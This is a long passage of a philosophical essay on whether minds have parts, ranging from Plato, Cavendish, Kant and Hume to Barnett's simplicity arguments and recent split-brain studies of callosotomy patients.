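This shows a real conflict, since he can't do both. But the same is true of a man who is offered hot, sweet tea and wants the heat but not the sweetness. He can't drink one without the other, yet few people would conclude that his appetite has two parts. If incompatible actions were enough to divide a mind, we would need a new part for almost every difficult choice between dishes.

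Cavendish had another reason to think that love and hate need different subjects. She suggested in 1663 that rational matter expands in love and contracts in hate. If so, the same bit of matter could hardly do both at once. But it would be circular to use this theory to argue that the mind is material, because the theory already treats the passions as movements of matter. Chamberlain finds the theory implausible because it implies that loving virtue and hating vice are contraries, although they plainly go well together.

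### Two forces on one body

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected to Plato's argument on the grounds that we can certainly have two incompatible desires, even though we can't satisfy both. Barry and Nally develop this objection into a dilemma in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*. In Plato's general principle, "opposites" seems to mean states that one simple thing can't have together without contradiction, such as moving and not moving. In his example of the thirsty man, it seems to mean desires that can't both be satisfied. If the word changes its meaning, the argument is invalid. If it keeps the stricter meaning, Plato has to show that having both desires would be contradictory.

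The difference is easy to miss because "he doesn't want to drink" is ambiguous. If it means that he has no desire to drink, it contradicts "he wants to drink." But it usually means that he wants not to drink, which is compatible with his also wanting to drink. One person can have both desires, just as one man can promise the same evening to two friends, even though he can't keep both promises.

Barry and Nally give the example of a simple body that stays where it is because two equally strong forces act on it, one pushing and the other pulling. This involves no contradiction, so the body doesn't need a separate part for each force. The example comes from Kant, who distinguished logical opposition from real opposition in an early essay. In logical opposition, one statement denies what the other affirms, so they can't both be true of the same thing. In real opposition, as nLab's *Attempt to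 Introduce the Concept of Negative Quantities into Philosophy* explains, two things only cancel each other's effects, as when opposite forces act on a single point mass, which has no parts.

If desires oppose each other as forces do, a simple soul could want to drink and want not to, even at the same moment. Plato himself describes desire as drawing something towards us and aversion as pushing it away. Descartes describes two opposite pushes on the pineal gland, which don't imply that there are two glands. So it isn't clear why he needed to deny that the soul could be pulled in two directions. He could have rejected Cavendish's fourth premise and held that the conflict occurs within a simple soul.

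The comparison is imperfect because forces usually act on a body from outside, whereas a person's desires are her own states. Barry and Nally doubt that desires, as Plato describes them, are literally pushes and pulls, but they offer a way to rescue his argument. They argue that people tend to do what they want, other things being equal, and that in a simple soul, one without parts, other things are always equal. If a simple soul wanted to drink and also wanted not to, it would both drink and not drink. That is impossible, so a soul in conflict can't be simple.

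Some defenders of Plato's argument admit that its most basic version fails, and they defend a more complicated one. But it is hard to see why other things must be equal in a soul without parts, since the desire not to drink can itself stop a thirsty man from drinking. Two forces can likewise keep each other from moving a point, which has no parts. To defend the argument, one would have to explain why one state of a thing without parts can't keep another from taking effect.

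Conflicting decisions may be harder to combine than conflicting desires. It is easy to imagine someone wanting both to accept a job and to turn it down, but much harder to imagine someone fully deciding to do both. If someone did, the case for two deciders would be stronger. Ordinary temptation, however, consists of wanting incompatible things, and it usually ends when the person decides.

### Parts that can't come apart

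The English philosopher Henry More, whom Cavendish criticised in her *Philosophical Letters* (1664), agreed with her that the soul has parts but thought it was immaterial. As Chamberlain explains, More believed that everything takes up space, including spirits. He thought that, unlike bodies, spirits can pass through other things and can't be cut into pieces. He compared a spirit to rays of light, which nobody can cut off from their source.

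Henry More used the passions to argue that the soul is spread through the body. He reasoned that nobody would choose to suffer fear or jealousy, so these feelings arise against our will. He thought the soul produced them in the heart and stomach, while in the head it wished to be rid of them. He therefore accepted that conflict shows that the mind has parts, and denied only that whatever has parts is material.

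In Descartes' strict sense, these regions of the soul aren't parts, because none of them could exist without the others. More's soul would have a top and a bottom and still be indivisible. Descartes would have denied that anything could be both extended and indivisible, since he held that we can divide any extended thing in thought. If a soul takes up space, it seems that we can at least imagine half of it. Chamberlain suggests that Cavendish could have used Descartes' argument against More.

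Cavendish argued that minds actually divide, and so must be divisible. On Chamberlain's reading, she thought the parts of a mind form a whole when they work towards the same end. If a thousand eyes saw an object in exactly the same way, she wrote, they would be "but as one eye". Love and hate aim at different ends, so when a man loves and hates the same woman, his mind has literally split. Chamberlain admires this reply, but concedes that More might not accept Cavendish's account of what makes a whole.

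Dividing the mind in two also seems to lose the conflict it was meant to explain. If one mind loves the woman and another hates her, it is unclear who is torn. Chamberlain suggests two answers Cavendish could give. One human being may have two minds, or a mind may be united to some degree because both its parts want what is good for the man and disagree only about how to get it.

More could still reply that things can work against each other without separating. If a driver presses the brake and the accelerator together, they oppose each other, but the car stays in one piece. They are separable because a mechanic can take one out and leave the other, not because they can oppose each other.

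To show that love and hate are in separate parts of the mind, Cavendish would need a similar reason to think that what hates could exist without what loves. The man might stop loving the woman and go on hating her, but that isn't enough, because a ball can stop spinning and go on rolling even though both are modes of one ball.

Conflict alone therefore shows that a mind can have opposing states, which a mind without parts could also have. It also does not show that each side is a sub-agent, since the man's love and hate, like a craving for wine, may have no beliefs of their own.

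## Does the unity of thought prove that the thinker is simple?

Philosophers who believed in a simple soul also argued from the unity of thought. To understand a line of verse, a reader has to have all its words in mind together. If several people each think of one word, none of them thinks the line. These philosophers concluded that whatever thinks the line can't be several things.

Immanuel Kant called this argument the "Achilles" of its kind, after the greatest Greek warrior at Troy, because it seems to survive even the closest inspection. He set it out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), mainly in order to criticise it. It goes roughly like this:

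1. A composite thing consists of several substances, and whatever it does is the sum of what they do.
2. Some effects can come about this way. The motion of a body, for example, is the combined motion of its parts.
3. If a composite thing had a thought, each part of it would have part of the thought, and only all the parts together would have the whole.
4. But pieces of a thought in different beings never make up a whole thought, just as single words in different beings never make up a verse.
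5. So only a simple substance can think.

Descartes said that he could distinguish no parts in himself. The Achilles argument has a stronger conclusion, that nothing with parts can think, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone can see into their own mind.

William James gave the best-known version of the example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together. James was attacking the theory that complicated mental states are built out of simpler ones. He didn't conclude that we have simple souls, and later in the same book he argued that psychologists could do without the soul. He believed that the thought of a sentence was one undivided state, which leaves open whether the thinker is undivided too.

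The example of the twelve men is convincing partly because each man is himself a thinker and can't tell what the others are thinking. But presumably no brain cell thinks even one word. The example shows that twelve separate thinkers don't become one thinker just by standing close together, but it leaves open whether a thinker can consist of things that don't think.

### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz also had a reason to deny this. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in a simple substance, not in a machine.

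This is easily read as the objection that pushing and pulling could never explain why anything feels like something. That objection may be fair, but it doesn't support the view that the thinker is a simple substance, because a visitor who could somehow inspect a thing without parts would find even less there to explain a perception.

William Hasker, who defends a form of dualism in a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), thinks readers have often missed the force of Leibniz's mill passage. He argues that a complex conscious state can't be spread out among the machine's many parts, and that this would be just as true if the parts were transistors or neurons rather than pieces pushing one another. On this reading, the mill is another version of the Achilles argument.

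A materialist can answer that the visitor is looking at the wrong scale. Inside an enlarged adding machine, a visitor would see only cogs, none of which adds, but with patience could work out from their movements that the machine does. Nobody has yet done the same for perception, so the comparison shows only that a whole can do something that none of its parts does.

### Can a whole have a power that its parts lack?

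The English theologian Samuel Clarke and the freethinker Anthony Collins argued about this question in a series of pamphlets between 1706 and 1708. Clarke held that matter always consists of distinct parts. If a piece of matter were conscious, either each particle would have its own consciousness, which would make many minds instead of one, or the whole would have a consciousness that none of its parts had. Clarke thought the second option was impossible, because the powers of a whole are only the sum of the powers of its parts.

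Collins replied that wholes often have powers that their parts lack. A rose smells sweet, although no single particle of it can produce that smell. A ball is round, although we could cut it into pieces that aren't.

Clarke answered each example. The pieces of a ball aren't round, but they have shapes, and the ball's roundness is just those shapes fitted together, so the whole has the same general kind of property as its parts. The sweetness we experience when we smell a rose is an effect the rose has on us, not something in the rose. Consciousness doesn't seem to fit either description. It isn't made of smaller consciousnesses fitted together, and it can't be merely an effect on an observer, because a conscious being has it whether or not anyone else is observing.

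Collins suggested that consciousness might still be like roundness. Perhaps it is a special form of a more general property that particles do have, such as motion. Clarke found this absurd because he thought motions could combine only into more motion.

Clarke was right about the rose. We can't explain what a perceiver is by pointing to qualities that exist only for perceivers. But his general rule depends heavily on what counts as the same kind of property. Living things appear to consist entirely of particles with properties like position and charge, yet being alive seems very different in kind from having those properties.

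Consciousness may be harder to explain than life, and many philosophers think that no description of particles will ever imply that anyone is conscious. Even if they are right, Clarke's conclusion doesn't follow. Consciousness would then be something over and above the physical facts, but it could still belong to a whole brain, which has parts.

### Hume's bundle

The Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the idea that a thought needs a thinker behind it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he reported that whenever he looked for himself, he found only some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or pain, and never a self that had it. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions that follow one another very rapidly.

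For Descartes, a pain was a mode and so could not exist without a mind. Hume thought that each perception could exist without the others and needed nothing to support it. He pointed out that if a substance is whatever can exist by itself, perceptions would count as substances. On his view, then, minds have parts in the strictest sense. But his view also implies that a toothache could exist without being anyone's, which is hard to imagine.

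Hume also explained why people believe in a simple self. When the parts of a thing are closely related, we picture it almost as easily as something with no parts. We then treat it as simple and invent a "principle of union" to hold its parts together.

But Hume needed to say why the thoughts of James's twelve men, which are also a collection of perceptions, don't form one mind while the thoughts of a single reader do. His answer was that the perceptions in a mind resemble and cause one another. That isn't enough, because twelve men in conversation also cause each other to have similar thoughts.

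In an appendix published in 1740, Hume admitted that he could not explain what unites our successive perceptions in consciousness. He wrote that there would be no difficulty if perceptions belonged to something simple, or if the mind perceived a real connection between them, but he could accept neither. It isn't clear exactly what had gone wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consciousness may have struck him as more than a bundle of independent perceptions.

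A real connection between experiences would explain the unity of thought as well as a simple soul would, so Hume's confession doesn't prove that the soul is simple. The British philosopher Barry Dainton has proposed such a connection. He says that some experiences are "co-conscious", meaning that a subject has them together, and he doesn't analyse this relation further. On this view, the twelve words form one thought in the reader but not in the twelve men, because only the reader's experiences of them are co-conscious.

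The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the two approaches to two ways of explaining why John and Mary are relatives. We can say that both belong to the Jackson family, or trace a chain of parents and children from one to the other. Those who follow Dainton give the second kind of answer. Critics may complain that "co-conscious" only names what needed explaining, but it isn't obvious that a simple soul explains any more, since we would still want to know how its experiences come to be experienced together.

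### Kant's "I"

Kant criticized this argument in a chapter on what he called paralogisms, which are invalid arguments that we are tempted to accept because of the nature of reason itself. In the Second Paralogism, he said the whole argument depends on the claim that many ideas can form a single thought only if they all belong to one absolutely simple subject. He then asked how anyone could know this.

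The claim that a unified thought requires a simple thinker isn't true by definition. A thought made up of many ideas has a collective unity, and as far as the concepts go, that unity might come from several substances acting together, as the motion of a body comes from the motions of its parts. We can't learn that the claim is true from experience either, because experience never shows us that something must be so, and nobody has experienced absolute simplicity. Kant also denied that pure reasoning could establish it, but his denial depends on his theory of knowledge, which not everyone accepts.

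Kant thought the conviction comes from the way we imagine other minds. We can't observe someone else's thinking, so we put ourselves in their place and attach our own "I think" to their thoughts. Even if the ideas that make up a thought were spread among many subjects, he wrote, the "I" could not be, so we assume that whatever thinks must be single too.

Kant argued that our idea of the "I" is simple only because it has no definite content. It refers to something that has thoughts, without describing what that thing is like. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the thinker is simple because the idea is. Similarly, a small-scale map might show Paris as a dot without streets only because the map leaves them out.

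Kant made the point more briefly when he rewrote the chapter for the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787). By definition, the "I" in any act of thinking is one and can't be divided into several subjects. It doesn't follow that the thing that thinks is a simple substance, because the "I" would be single in this way even if that thing had parts. He added that finding out whether anything is simple usually takes hard work, so it would be surprising if we could learn it so easily from the "I", which he called "the poorest of all representations".

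Kant objected to the proof, not to its conclusion. He didn't claim that the soul has parts, and he didn't explain how several things acting together could produce one thought. A defender of the simple soul could fairly ask for that explanation. But anyone who says that a composite thinker is impossible has to prove it, and Kant seems to be right that the example of the verse doesn't prove it.

Kant also doubted that proving the soul's simplicity would be of much use. The German philosopher Moses Mendelssohn had argued that a simple soul can't perish, because it has no parts to lose and so can't disappear gradually. Kant replied that consciousness comes in degrees, so a soul without parts could still fade to nothing, as a note on a piano does.

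In a footnote, Kant went further and suggested that a simple soul might divide. If all its powers dropped to half their strength and the missing half continued to exist outside it, there would be two souls where there had been one, although the original never consisted of two substances. Kant called such ideas fancies but thought them no worse than his opponents' speculations.

Descartes would probably not have accepted the example. By his test for a real distinction, if half of a soul's power could go on existing alone, that half was a separable part from the start. This is a good answer, but it means that to know his mind had no parts, Descartes would need to know that it could never divide in this way. He could hardly learn that by looking inward and finding a single "I".

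### What if Smith became two people?

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1967), in *The Simplicity of the Soul*, tests this with a story. Smith's body is cut in half, and each half grows into a complete human body. Each body belongs to a person who talks and thinks normally and remembers Smith's life from the inside. As far as anyone can discover, neither has a better claim to be continuous with Smith.

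If Smith split into two people, whom Bennett calls Smith1 and Smith2, they couldn't both be identical to Smith, since they would be different people from each other. Bennett doesn't think this settles whether a person can split, because the same puzzle arises for amoebas, which do split.

Bennett invents an opponent, whom he calls "Descartes", to argue that a mind could never divide in this way. Bennett doesn't claim that the real Descartes would have said all of it. The opponent asks us to imagine having the operation. He says we can imagine waking up and hearing about someone else with the same memories, but we can't imagine waking up as both people. He concludes that only one of them continues the original mind, and that the other has a new mind that merely resembles it.

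Nothing about the first-person view guarantees a difference between the two. One of them might have a shifty look or strange gaps in his memory, but to insist that he must is only to deny that the case could happen as described.

The opponent might say instead that the difference is on the inside. He tells Smith before the operation, "Only one of those minds will be yours, and you will know which." Afterwards, Smith1 and Smith2 each think the prediction was right, because each finds it obvious that he is Smith. Bennett argues that if both are sure the prediction came true, it was false.

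The first-person view shows only that nobody can imagine being two people at once. This doesn't prove that it can't happen. We have dreamless sleep most nights, for example, though we can't imagine it from the inside.

A dualist could still say that one of the two is Smith and that nobody, including the two themselves, will ever know which. This is consistent, but the original argument was supposed to rest on what each of us can tell from the inside, and the two cases are exactly alike from the inside.

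Memory doesn't help to identify the real Smith. Kant pointed out that when one elastic ball strikes another, it can pass on all of its motion. If substances could pass on their thoughts and memories in the same way, the last in a row would remember everything that had happened to the others as if it had happened to itself.

Bennett admits that the case is strange. Suppose Smith learns that his mind will divide into Smith1, who will have a happy life, and Smith2, who will have a miserable one. It makes no sense for him to feel calm on the grounds that the two lives cancel out. If he hopes to become Smith1 and fears becoming Smith2, he has accepted that only one of them will be him. Perhaps he should be indifferent because he is about to stop existing, but that doesn't seem obviously right. So the division of a mind would upset our ordinary ways of thinking about the future, but that doesn't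 make division impossible.

The story also illustrates Bennett's objection to Kant, who tested claims about minds by asking whether he could know himself to be a mind of that kind. Bennett respects the test but thinks Kant relied on it too much. We believe that some creatures are conscious without being able to think "I think", though none of us could know ourselves to be one of them. Bennett also asks whether an organism could be exactly on the borderline between one creature with a mind and two creatures with a mind each. The question still seems reasonable, even though nobody could find this out about themselves.

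### Why can't a pair of people be conscious?

The view that the soul is simple still has defenders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia (revised April 2025) notes a recent revival of interest in Descartes' style of argument. Much of the discussion has been about David Barnett. *You are Simple* (2010) starts from his observation, which hardly anyone would deny, that if two people each pinch their own arm, each feels a pain but the pair feels nothing. Barnett thinks that no pair of conscious beings could ever be conscious, and he looks for the best explanation of why.

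Two parts may be too few, but it seems just as absurd that the world's population as a whole could be in bliss while every person in it was in agony.

Connecting two people as brain hemispheres are connected doesn't make it any easier for Barnett to believe that the pair is conscious. He imagines scientists who shrink two people to the size of Paul McCartney's brain hemispheres, train them to exchange signals as the hemispheres did, and put them in McCartney's skull. Someone pinches his arm, his head turns, and his mouth says "Stop that!" McCartney might conceivably survive all this, but Barnett's doubt about the pair inside remains.

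Changing the parts doesn't help, since a pair of carrots or neurons is no better a candidate for a thinker than a pair of people. Nor does it help to say that a pair is a mere collection while a brain has a structure, because the two people in the skull also form a structure, which would no longer exist if they left.

Barnett then tries all of these at once. He imagines the neurons of a brain scattered over the earth in separate containers and linked by radio, so that they still control a body. On Mondays, a person works each radio in place of the neuron. He finds it absurd that anyone could be identical to this system when people work the radios, and no less absurd when neurons do. Finally, he imagines goggles so powerful that McCartney's body looks like a galaxy of widely separated particles. Barnett thinks that this galaxy couldn't be tasting French fries, and concludes that pairs of people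 aren't conscious because they aren't simple.

Barnett's argument works only if he has considered every serious explanation. Mills (2020) explains in *Consciousness and Topology* that the philosopher Rory Madden thinks Barnett has missed one. According to Madden, we ordinarily think of a conscious being as one connected piece. A pair of people is in two pieces, so we don't count it as a conscious being. Barnett's most persuasive examples, the scattered neurons and the galaxy of particles, are also full of gaps, which may be why we doubt that they are conscious.

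Another possible explanation comes from Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher who in 1967 proposed that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Putnam added a rule that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain separately, because he didn't want a swarm of bees to count as one sufferer. This rule would exclude pairs of people but not brains. Barnett objects that it contradicts the rest of Putnam's theory, because if only organisation matters, it should make no difference whether the parts are bees or neurons. This is a fair objection to Putnam, but someone who thinks the material does matter can accept the rule, although they would have to explain why conscious parts should prevent the whole from being conscious.

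A more general worry is that we are bad at guessing what large systems can do by picturing their parts. Someone looking through Barnett's goggles would find it equally hard to believe that the galaxy of particles was alive or digesting food. Yet the particles are McCartney's body seen up close, and that body is alive and digests food.

Barnett (2008) had earlier connected his intuition with several famous thought experiments in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*. He lists a nation of people who together imitate a brain, Putnam's bees, and the idea that a body just like ours could lack consciousness. If a single intuition lies behind all of them, they are not independent pieces of evidence against materialism. Barnett says he doesn't expect to persuade a confident materialist.

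### One owner or a partless owner?

Hasker relies less on imagined cases. When someone looks around a room, the experience contains far more information than a single neuron could carry, so no neuron has all of it. If each neuron had a small piece, none would be aware of the whole, just as none of the men with one word each is aware of all the words.

Most materialists would answer that the whole brain, or the whole person, has the experience. Hasker doesn't think this is enough, because whatever a complex object does consists of its parts working together. But a whole can have a property without each part having a share of it. A rope can have a knot in it even though no short stretch of it is slightly knotted. Hasker could reply that a knot is just the way the stretches of rope curve, whereas an experience seems to be more than neurons firing. Perhaps it is, but this is Clarke's problem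 again. It concerns what experiences are, and doesn't show that whatever has them lacks parts.

The same gap appears in a debate in *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* (2018), where J. P. Moreland argues from the unity of consciousness to dualism and Tim Bayne rejects such arguments. Bayne accepts that a person's experiences are unified but takes their subject to be an animal, so he can agree with Moreland that there is one consciousness with one owner. To reach a simple soul, Moreland must also show that the owner has no parts, and the unity of experience alone gives a materialist no reason to accept that.

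In *Combining Minds*, Luke Roelofs rejects an earlier step, the claim that pieces of a thought in different beings can never make up a whole. Roelofs argues that experiences belonging to different subjects can form a unified whole, provided that each contains some indication of the others. The model is the way we see a cup as having a back, although the back is out of sight. Each of James's twelve men had only his own word, with no indication of the others. If each experienced his word as a fragment of the sentence, it would be less obvious that nobody was thinking the sentence, although many people will still feel that the men are only separate thinkers who know a lot about each other.

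Rickabaugh (2018) explains in *Against Emergent Dualism* that Hasker believes the soul is an emergent substance that arises from a working brain. One of Hasker's reasons is that some patients with divided brains seem to have two centres of consciousness, which he says is hard to reconcile with a soul that has no internal divisions. He thinks an emergent soul can better account for both the unity of consciousness and its division. If such a soul can split when the brain does, it isn't indivisible in Descartes' sense, even though Hasker's case for it began with Leibniz's mill.

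## Does cutting the brain in two divide the mind?

Hasker was thinking of people with severe epilepsy. Since the early 1940s, surgeons have treated some patients whom drugs don't help by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The cut makes it harder for a seizure in one half to spread to the other. After this operation, called a callosotomy, most patients walk, talk and deal with other people much as before, and say they feel no different. But in the 1960s the American neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga devised tests in which these patients behave as if two people were answering.

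### The key and the ring

The tests rely on how the brain is wired. Each half, or hemisphere, receives the opposite half of the visual scene. If you look straight at someone's nose, everything to the left of the nose goes first to your right hemisphere, and everything to the right goes first to your left. Each hemisphere also mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere controls speech. Normally this makes no difference, because the corpus callosum carries information across and our eyes keep moving, so both hemispheres soon receive the whole scene.

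*Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes a trial that Sperry published in 1974. A patient looks at a point between two screens, which also hide her hands. For a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes, the word "key" appears on the left and the word "ring" on the right. When the experimenter asks what she saw, she says "ring" and denies that there was another word. The experimenter then asks her to find the object with her left hand, and she picks out a key by touch, although a ring and a keyring are also there. When the experimenter asks what she has found, she says it is a ring.

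The usual explanation is that only the left hemisphere, which controls speech, received "ring", and only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, received "key". No information about the key reached the left hemisphere, so she could name only the ring. Neurologists call it a disconnection syndrome when one half of the brain can't use what only the other half has received.

A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why. The researchers MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit on Joe's left and taught him to play a guessing game with himself. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number until he said the right one. It looks very much as if one agent was helping another. But de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that Joe may have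 known the digit all along and only had trouble saying it, in which case the game helped him find the word.

Their review is unusual because researchers from both sides of the dispute wrote it together. They agree that the patients' ordinary lives are hard to reconcile with their having two minds. Joe Bogen, a neurosurgeon who performed some of the early operations, called this their "social ordinariness". If a second conscious being, unable to speak, had emerged in a patient's right hemisphere, one would expect it to have made itself known at home somehow. But nobody has systematically observed the patients outside the laboratory in much detail.

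### One agent with split perception?

By the 2010s the textbook account was that a callosotomy patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. According to *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017), nobody had measured how strong this effect was. An absolute effect would suggest two independent agents, but a large, incomplete one would not.

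In *Split brain*, the Dutch psychologist Yair Pinto, with Neville and other colleagues (2017), tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The patients had to detect and locate things that appeared on either side, and recognise their orientation and identity. They answered sometimes with the left hand, sometimes with the right and sometimes aloud.

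The patients noticed things anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised location, orientation and identity well above chance, whichever way they answered. This included answering with the right hand about things on the left, which should have gone badly if each hemisphere housed its own agent with its own hand. The result was the same on trials where the patients said they were confident, so they weren't just guessing well, as people sometimes do about things they haven't consciously seen.

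Yet the patients could not compare the two sides. The science blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that DDC couldn't tell whether two things on opposite sides were the same or different, though the patients could compare things on the same side. De Haan and colleagues describe a similar split in another of Pinto's tasks. The patient was much better at matching pictures to each other on the left and at matching pictures to words on the right, regardless of which hand he used or whether he spoke.

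Pinto proposes that one agent perceives everything and controls the whole body, but receives two streams of visual information that never combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. Pinto's explanation fits the reports of both patients, who said that they saw the entire visual field, felt and controlled their entire body, and had noticed no loss of unity since the operation.

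The argument moves rather quickly from action to experience. Schechter and Bayne (2021) summarise it in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*: DDC remains a unitary agent and thus has a unified consciousness. But one agent and one consciousness are different things, and with enough practice two people could perhaps learn to respond to lights and shapes as one person would. The review by de Haan and colleagues makes this distinction harder to see by counting a consciousness as split if each hemisphere houses "an independent conscious agent".

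### Could one half be giving the other hints?

Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz thought the hemispheres might be cueing each other, a less surprising explanation for Pinto's results. After Pinto replied, they restated the idea with two colleagues in *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018). They suggest that a movement of the eyes or face, too small for an observer to notice, could let one hemisphere pick up where something had appeared to the other. DDC and DDV had lived with a divided brain for decades, so they had had a long time to learn to use such cues.

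An earlier patient, LB, knew he was doing something similar. When Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed numbers from 2 to 9 on his left, he named them correctly but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Someone who simply saw an 8 would have no reason to take longer to name it than to name a 3.

Pinto and his colleagues answered that cueing should take time, and that DDC was no slower when he pointed with the "wrong" hand. Volz and colleagues replied that he might have become very fast at cueing, and that he could also have pointed correctly without it in two ways. Fibres deep in the brain, which surgeons leave intact, may carry rough information about location. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side, so the hemisphere that received the stimulus might have controlled the pointing itself. Same-side control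 can't explain spoken answers to things on the left, but Pinto's team had not published reaction times for those answers, and a delay of even 200 or 300 milliseconds would have suggested cueing.

A hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side can also make two separate responses look like one joined thought. A patient called JW saw "arrow" with one hemisphere and "bow" with the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. He seemed to have combined the words, so the experimenters tried "hot" and "dog". His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun.

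The two camps also disagree about what Pinto found. Volz and colleagues write that the patient could report across the divide where a stimulus was, but not what it was. Cueing would produce this pattern, since a twitch can convey "upper left" but not "rabbit". But the 2017 paper reports above-chance recognition of identity with every kind of response. If that is right, cueing can explain the results only if the cues carried more than location. They could have, because someone who knows that the picture must be one of a few familiar ones needs only a small hint to pick the right one.

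Pinto has not changed his mind. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), a follow-up by Pinto, Villa and colleagues, states in its subtitle that automatic processes are split "but conscious processes remain unified".

### Four patients in Bielefeld

Surgeons now rarely perform complete callosotomies, so each new patient matters. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four patients treated in Bielefeld, Germany. Three of them, NR, TJ and LJ, had complete callosotomies. In the fourth patient, BT, the surgeons left about a centimetre of fibres in the splenium, at the very back of the corpus callosum, for technical reasons.

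In the main touch test, the experimenter touched a finger of the blindfolded patient, who then indicated either the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other hand. In the other tests, patients said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to the left or right of their gaze, and named objects placed in one hand. The numbers of correct answers were as follows.

| Patient | Touch, same hand | Touch, across hands | Fingers seen on right | Fingers seen on left | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
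|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (about 1 cm left) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| NR (complete) | 7/8 | 3/8 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| TJ (complete) | 26/26 | 4/30 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 6/6 | 0/1 |
| LJ (complete) | 3/4 | 0/3 | no result | no result | 4/5 | 1/5 |

TJ's results are the most convincing. She never made a mistake when she answered with the hand that was touched, but when she answered with the other hand, she got only four right out of 30, and guessing would have given her seven or eight. Her naming test has just one left-hand trial because she kept insisting that she felt nothing in that hand, and the researchers stopped to spare her frustration. Yet when they touched the fingers of that hand and let her answer with its thumb, she found the spot every time.

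She also had to copy patterns with coloured blocks. With her dominant right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and after struggling she said that something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she quickly made five of six patterns correctly, and the other came out as a mirror image. When the experimenter asked aloud for hand gestures, her left hand made only four out of 12, but it copied nine out of nine when she could see the gesture. So her left hand could make gestures well enough, but spoken instructions often failed to reach whatever controlled it.

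The other two complete cases are weaker evidence. LJ failed all three attempts across hands, but someone who could do the task half the time would fail three in a row one time in eight. NR is an awkward case because he copied every block pattern with either hand and made all but one of the requested left-hand gestures. His family said he had practised similar block tasks in rehabilitation, and the researchers suggest that both his hemispheres may handle speech comprehension and spatial tasks.

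NR also named three of five objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it just misses statistical significance if a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. They count BT's four out of five as a success, so the disconnected patient named only one object fewer than the connected one. NR is unlikely to have named three objects by luck unless he knew in advance which five to expect. Some information about objects in his left hand may therefore have reached speech, although he could not reliably match a touch on one hand to the other.

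The researchers had expected the splenium to keep BT's vision unified, since it connects visual areas, while touch and language would show the usual split. Instead, he behaved on every test like someone whose corpus callosum was intact. Earlier patients with similar remnants had shown some deficits within months of surgery, but BT's brain had had about six years to reorganise. Since nobody had tested him soon after the operation, it isn't clear whether he recovered his unity or never lost it.

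### Scans, films and a repeat of Pinto's task

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025), a companion imaging study, measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rises and falls together while patients rest in a scanner. The results matched the patients' behaviour. This coordination largely broke down after a complete cut, but in BT it resembled that of people who had never had surgery.

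A few brain networks involved in sensation and movement stayed synchronized across the hemispheres even after a complete cut, although the patients behaved as if the hemispheres were disconnected. To find out why, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. The film increased synchrony between the hemispheres across many networks, perhaps only because both hemispheres were receiving the same film. Two strangers in a cinema might also show similar brain activity despite having separate minds, so synchrony is weak evidence that information is passing between the hemispheres.

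The Bielefeld tests did not settle the argument with Pinto. His main finding was that patients could respond to things on either side with either hand or aloud, but patients in the Bielefeld test of vision answered only aloud. Michael Miller, the senior member of the American team, addressed this gap in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Some of the German patients had done a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and their results gave no sign of unified control. Miller also mentioned patients with only partial cuts who showed no disconnection on any task. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, was to defend the original findings at the same symposium.

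Both sides may be right about their own patients. NR, TJ and LJ took part less than three years after surgery, whereas DDC and DDV had decades to adapt. If so, the disagreement is about what changed during those decades. The patients' hemispheres might have become slightly better connected through the deeper fibres, or the patients might have become very good at cueing.

### One stream of consciousness or two?

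These tests measure what information is available for which response, so they test access unity and don't measure consciousness directly. Almost everyone accepts that callosotomy damages access unity, at least in the laboratory. It is much less clear whether the patient's experiences also stop being experienced together.

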